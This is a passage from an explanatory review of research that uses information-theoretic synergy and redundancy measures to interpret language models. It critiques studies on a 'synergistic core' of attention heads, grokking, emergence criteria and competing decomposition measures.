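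These results show that the ranking identifies components that matter, but not that they matter because of synergy. High-ranking heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the randomly selected heads come from the whole model. The experiment would give the same result if the middle layers mattered more for mathematics for some reason other than synergy. A fairer comparison would use random heads from the same layers, preferably with outputs of similar size, but the paper reports no such control.

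### Training half the heads

The last experiment tested whether the core is also a good part of a model to train. The researchers took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, and updated only half of its attention heads: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. They trained each version in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce written solutions. In reinforcement learning, it generated its own solutions, eight per step for 5,000 steps, and training favored those that earned a higher reward.

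Under reinforcement learning, with five runs per condition, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. The effect size (Hedges' g) was about 1.4 relative to training random heads and about 5.0 relative to training redundant heads. Under supervised training, the three conditions did not differ significantly.

An effect size measures the difference between two averages in units of the spread between runs, so a value of 5.0 can reflect an accuracy gain of only a few percentage points if the runs are very similar. With only five runs per condition, an effect of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, which is fairly weak evidence. If the spread was similar in all three conditions, the gap between random and redundant heads makes up most of the gap between synergistic and redundant heads. In that case, the experiment shows more clearly that redundant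 heads are a poor choice for training than that synergistic heads are a good one.

For each run, the researchers reported the highest MATH score among six checkpoints. They did this in every condition, so it does not obviously favor one, but it raises all the reported scores, especially where scores fluctuate most. The comparison also has the same problem with depth as the ablation experiments, because a random half includes heads from all layers.

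Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the contrast between the two methods by citing earlier findings that supervised training encourages memorization and reinforcement learning encourages generalization. They argue that a model can memorize facts anywhere, while generalization depends on the core. But the two methods also used different training data, and the reinforcement learning problems came from the same collection as the test problems. Evaluating the models on an unfamiliar kind of task would test the claim about generalization more directly.

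### Are the middle layers dispensable?

The importance of the middle layers seems to conflict with several studies that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite. *ShortGPT* argues that layers in language models are more redundant than expected. Others found that models can learn to skip their middle layers, or that these layers are similar enough that some can be removed. Other evidence supports the middle layers' importance, including findings that they hold richer representations and help models handle data unlike their training data.

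They reply that middle layers looked dispensable in the pruning studies because the tests were too easy to require a model to integrate different pieces of information. Adding noise to the core lowered MATH scores, which is consistent with this explanation.

The first ablation experiment fits this reply less well. Many of its prompts were very simple, such as naming the parts of speech in a sentence or subtracting 5 apples from 15, yet removing high-synergy heads still changed the output more than removing random ones. The findings may not conflict, because a change in probabilities need not produce a wrong answer, and deleting a whole layer is a different intervention from deleting heads in several layers. Researchers could test the reply by pruning the same middle layers and comparing the loss on tasks that require different amounts of integration but are otherwise equally difficult.

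### Other measurements of attention heads

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) summarizes the findings on the synergistic core without retesting them. It also describes work by Gurnee and colleagues, who identified a band of intermediate layers using a different method, based on how a model represents concepts. Their result supports the view that middle layers have a distinct role but does not settle whether synergy explains that role.

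A more direct way to study synergy is to measure how combinations of heads affect the output. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) did this for ten heads of GPT-2, an older language model, on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The study evaluated all 1,024 possible combinations. The strongest synergy was between heads that detect repeated patterns and heads that suppress the wrong name. Three heads had almost no measurable effect on their own but contributed substantially in pairs, so testing heads one at a time would have missed them. The ten heads came from a circuit that earlier research had identified, so the study provides little evidence about where synergy is concentrated in the model as a whole.

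*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) used a different measure, which compares the information in groups of three heads with what would be expected from the pairs within them. In the first layer of GPT-2 and of BERT, a language model designed to analyze text, groups of three were redundant rather than synergistic. This agrees with Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that early layers are redundant, but it covers only the first layer, so it cannot confirm that synergy rises in the middle layers.

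## The case for using synergy to interpret AI systems (2026)

Much interpretability research works up from small pieces of a model. Some researchers look for circuits, small groups of connected components that produce a specific behavior, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Others train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature has one recognizable meaning.

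Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the study of circuits and features "bottom-up" and present information decomposition as a "top-down" complement. They argue that bottom-up work has isolated functional units well but often leaves unclear how those units cooperate. Synergy and redundancy describe how units cooperate but not what they represent, so an attention head can rank high for synergy whether it deals with grammar or arithmetic.

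Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, tried to connect the two. They applied the same ΦID scores to Qwen3-8B as it solved school mathematics problems, and again found the most synergistic heads in the middle layers. To see what those layers represent, they wrote word sequences that follow the same pattern in two separate vocabularies, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a classifier to recognize the pattern from a layer's output on sequences in one vocabulary, then tested it on sequences in the other. The classifier worked best in the middle layers, where individual words were harder to identify.

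So the layers with the most synergy also seem to hold more abstract information, though the test covered whole layers, not just the synergistic heads. The core's location also depended on what the researchers measured. When they scored only the feed-forward blocks, synergy rose gradually with depth, without a sharp peak in the middle.

### Synergy at single tokens

The January 2026 study averaged synergy over many prompts and tokens. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring it at individual tokens to find when a model's output depends on several heads jointly. Circuit researchers could then focus on those heads.

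The proposal relies on the fact that mutual information is an average over individual outcomes, each with its own value:

i(x;y) = log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)]

Suppose the inputs to XOR are 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Knowing either input alone leaves the probability of that output at one half, so it provides 0 bits of information. Knowing both raises the probability to 1, providing 1 bit. A researcher would still need many prompts to estimate these probabilities, even for a single token.

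For attention heads, this is only a proposal, but there is related work. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) decomposes the information that two passages of text provide about a third. It blocks a language model's attention to one or both passages and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the third. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* measured combinations of heads in a circuit that researchers had already found by other means. Besides synergy, it found pairs that could largely substitute for each other, especially heads that detect repeated words and heads that continue repeated patterns.

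### A criterion for emergence

In an October 2026 paper with Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University, Rosas made a broader case for using synergy to interpret AI systems. According to the paper's disclosures, Rosas has received support from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

Riedl and Rosas object that AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" to mean several different things, which makes their claims impossible to compare. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) is an example of this loose usage. It uses a PID-inspired method to classify heads in models that process images and text, but it calls heads "redundant" when they provide almost no information, not when they repeat what other heads provide. The paper notes that its synergy score is not a true measure of synergy.

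Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behavior emergent only if its parts provide synergistic information about the outcomes that matter for the task. This makes synergy a necessary condition, although they later treat any positive amount as sufficient.

Synergy differs from the "emergent abilities" that Jason Wei and colleagues described in 2022, which small models lack and larger models have. Those abilities can be a product of how performance is scored. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, with independent errors, gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, it succeeds 59% of the time, so steady progress on digits looks like a leap in ability. Synergy concerns the parts of a single system, and Riedl and Rosas say that it does not depend on how performance is scored. But if a researcher chooses "correct or incorrect" as the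 target, the synergy calculation does depend on the scoring rule.

They describe three tests. One measures the synergy that pairs of parts have about their joint future. Another checks whether a summary of the whole system, V, predicts the future in a way that no individual part does. The third is the easiest to compute for large systems:

Ψ = I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X¹ₜ;Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(Xⁿₜ;Vₜ₊₁)]

Ψ is the information V gives about its own next value, minus the sum of the information each part alone gives about that value. If V is the parity of two random bits and the parity never changes, Ψ is 1 bit. If ten parts all store the same random bit and V is that bit, Ψ is −9 bits. Here the formula subtracts the same information ten times, so a negative score is inconclusive.

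The paper applies these ideas beyond single networks. In groups of ten language-model agents that had to guess numbers adding up to a hidden target, synergy was significantly above zero, but groups did better only when they had both synergy and redundancy. In a study of human-AI teams, people with AI assistance improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, and Riedl and Rosas argue that only synergy can explain the improvement.

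### Grokking

Riedl and Rosas also offer five conjectures, three of them about what happens inside a network. One of these three concerns grokking, in which a network suddenly generalizes long after it has memorized its training examples. They conjecture that redundancy dominates during memorization and abruptly gives way to synergy when the network generalizes.

Their explanation is that synergistic solutions are hard to find by gradual adjustment. When the answer is the parity of several inputs, no single input predicts it, so small changes to individual weights bring almost no improvement. Training therefore favors redundant information until it happens to reach a coordinated set of weights.

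The proposed test uses O-information, which is positive when redundancy dominates a group of variables and negative when synergy does. The results would support the conjecture if O-information changed from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy, and if a training penalty on O-information delayed that jump. A smooth drift in O-information that follows training accuracy would refute the conjecture.

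As partial support, they cite *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024). The three researchers trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. They grouped the 250 hidden neurons into ten clusters and repeatedly searched for the most synergistic and the most redundant combination of clusters.

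Redundancy was high at first, then fell rapidly as synergy rose. With a weak penalty on large weights, both later fell and rose again. In the final phase, as test accuracy rose, synergy decreased and redundancy increased. The shift to synergy thus came before the network generalized, and the change during generalization was the opposite of the one predicted. Clauw and colleagues suggest that the network was discarding interactions that were no longer needed. They tracked the most extreme combinations rather than the O-information of the whole layer, so this is not quite the test that Riedl and Rosas propose.

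Clauw and colleagues also trained the synergistic clusters on their own. With a stronger penalty on large weights, the clusters generalized in fewer training rounds than the full network had needed. However, they did not differ much from the leftover neurons, and the researchers call the finding preliminary.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) also studied grokking, but through circuits. According to the paper, a network makes continuous progress towards the general solution before its test accuracy improves. If so, synergy may also build up gradually, which would be more consistent with the early rise Clauw and colleagues found than an abrupt switch would be.

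### Uneven abilities

Language models can pass a bar exam and still fail simple puzzles. Riedl and Rosas conjecture that the models fail where the answer depends on several facts jointly. Their example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Walking makes sense for such a short distance, but the car has to be there to be washed.

They propose scoring tasks by the synergy between the relevant facts and the correct answer. The conjecture is wrong if accuracy is unrelated to this score, or if people's difficulty ratings explain the failures better.

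The score is hard to define because a single question has no mutual information. A researcher would need a family of questions, for instance with near and far destinations and with errands that do or do not require the car. The right answer is to drive if the destination is far or the errand requires the car. If all four combinations are equally common, this is the AND gate with its labels reversed. A different mix of questions would change the score without making any question harder or easier.

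Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) provide the closest thing to a large independent test in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*. They measured the information that images and text provide about the answers of 26 models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. On a general visual reasoning benchmark and a hallucination benchmark, models with more synergy tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.75. The correlations were weaker on a second hallucination benchmark (0.36, not statistically significant) and a medical benchmark (0.43).

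Accuracy was typically 20–30% lower on the second pair of benchmarks, where the models also showed less synergy. This appears to contradict the conjecture, which predicts more failures on tasks that require more synergy. But Xiu and colleagues measured information about the answer a model gave, whether or not it was correct, so low synergy could mean either that the task did not require the model to combine image and text or that the model failed to do so.

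The strong correlations could also have a simpler explanation. Images alone provided little information about the answers, so almost everything the image added to the text was synergy. A high synergy score may therefore mean little more than that the model used the image. Consistent with this, models with more synergy lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image.

### Step-by-step reasoning

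Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Riedl and Rosas conjecture that this spreads synergy over tokens. A model has a fixed number of layers to combine information for each token. To find the parity of twenty bits in one step, it would have to combine all twenty, but if it writes down the parity of the bits so far, it only has to combine that with the next bit.

They predict that reasoning models have less synergy per token than ordinary ones, and that extra steps help less on tasks that are hard to split up. Equal or higher synergy in a reasoning model would refute the conjecture.

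However, they suggest making this comparison with the synergy-redundancy rank, which cannot show that one model has less synergy overall. The synergy and redundancy ranks both run from first to last, so their differences average zero in any model. A valid comparison would need to measure synergy in bits, preferably adjusted for total information. It would also need to track information from layer to layer, which the January method does not do.

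### Objections and choices

Riedl and Rosas argue that PID need not replace mutual information or O-information, which critics might consider sufficient and easier to use. They see PID's main value as specifying what simpler measures capture, since mutual information does not distinguish synergy from redundancy. Critics might also object that hypergraphs or causal abstraction already describe interactions among many parts. Riedl and Rosas reply that these frameworks do not identify which type of information an interaction carries about a target.

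A third objection is that attention heads, groups of agents and human-AI teams have too little in common to share a framework. Riedl and Rosas accept that the mechanisms differ and say that the success of their hypotheses will determine whether the framework is more than an analogy. The argument therefore depends heavily on hypotheses that the paper does not test.

They also concede that the theory does not specify which parts, target, timescale or redundancy function to use. In a language model, a part could be a neuron, an attention head, an expert or a layer. They ask researchers to justify their choices and report how other choices change the results.

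Some of the choices affect whether a system counts as emergent at all. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) analyzes a measure called Hi-Fi, under which synergy and redundancy cannot both be above zero. With two sources, synergy is the amount by which the joint information exceeds the sum of the single-source informations, or zero if it does not. An appendix by Riedl and Rosas describes another measure, synergistic disclosure, which is the most that someone could reveal about the target without revealing anything about either source alone. The three measures give these amounts of synergy in bits:

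| Target | MMI | Synergistic disclosure | Hi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND of two bits | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Two independent bits side by side | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For AND, one can reveal whether the two inputs differ. If they do, the output must be 0, but neither input becomes easier to guess. For two independent bits, disclosure gives 1 bit of synergy because neither bit alone shows whether they match. Under Hi-Fi, the same pair has no synergy and fails the criterion.

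Interaction information, which equals synergy minus redundancy, shows how far such disagreements can go:

S − R = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y)

The right-hand side does not depend on the redundancy function, so more redundancy always means more synergy. Riedl and Rosas note that MMI is an upper bound on redundancy, which makes it the most lenient test of emergence. Hi-Fi gives the least synergy possible without negative redundancy. If the joint information exceeds the sum of the information from each source alone, as for XOR and AND, every measure between these limits gives positive synergy. Researchers who agree on the parts, target and timescale can then use the criterion to settle a dispute. If the joint information does not exceed the sum, whether synergy is positive may depend on the measure.

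The multi-agent study used MMI and checked the results with I_min. This is not a strict check, because the two measures agree on every row of this table. The paper's reporting guidelines recommend testing the calculation on two independent bits, because some of the measures give different results for them.

The same problem affects comparisons between studies. Xiu and colleagues use a definition that Bertschinger and colleagues introduced in 2014, and *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses it too, so neither study's figures are directly comparable with those from MMI.

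### How common synergy is

A criterion that requires only some synergy may also exclude very little. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) calculated the O-information of randomly generated systems. Synergy dominates in about 63% of all possible sets of correlations between three Gaussian variables. With eight variables, the researchers had to generate more than a thousand random systems to find one dominated by redundancy. They also proved that the average O-information falls without limit as random systems grow. If trained networks are at all similar, almost any large model would meet the criterion, and it would be more useful to test whether a model has more synergy than a comparable random system.

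In the same paper, the researchers found that pairwise models can underestimate synergy. They generated data with interactions among three or more variables, then fitted models that contain only pairwise interactions. The models matched the original averages and covariances to within about 1%, but they had less synergy, and the shortfall grew with the number of variables.

These models differ from the pairwise synergy in the language-model study, which covers two heads and their joint future, but both miss anything that exists only in larger groups. The pairwise figures therefore probably understate the synergy among hundreds of heads. It is unclear whether including the missing synergy would change the map of the synergistic core, because that synergy could be spread evenly over the layers or concentrated in some of them.

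Liardi and colleagues used only random and synthetic data, and they caution that real systems may be less synergistic. For example, evolution may favor redundancy because it protects against errors. Training with dropout also increased redundancy in the small networks of the 2024 study.

### A new version of ΦID

The measures are still changing. *DIPHINE* (2026) introduced a neural network method for estimating ΦID's sixteen terms. In November 2026, Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano redefined those terms in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*. They call ΦID's reliance on a chosen redundancy function arbitrary and start from synergy instead.

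The method builds two simplified versions of a system with two sources and one target. In each version, one source provides no information about the target beyond what the other provides. The method then blends the two versions to match the real system as closely as possible. Synergy is the remaining difference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Similar calculations for larger combinations determine all sixteen terms of ΦID.

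This version appears to solve a problem that affects the language-model results. For two independent units that each flip their own state at every step, it gives only unique information, whereas ΦID with MMI would usually give 2 bits of persistent synergy. When only the parity of the two units persists, the new version correctly gives only persistent synergy.

The researchers tested it on logic gates, simulated physical systems, brain models and share prices, but not on AI models. Repeating the January 2026 analysis with this version could show how much of the synergistic core comes from heads that are steady but unrelated. For continuous data, the current method assumes Gaussian variables, so anyone applying it to attention heads would first have to transform the heads' activity or sort it into bins.
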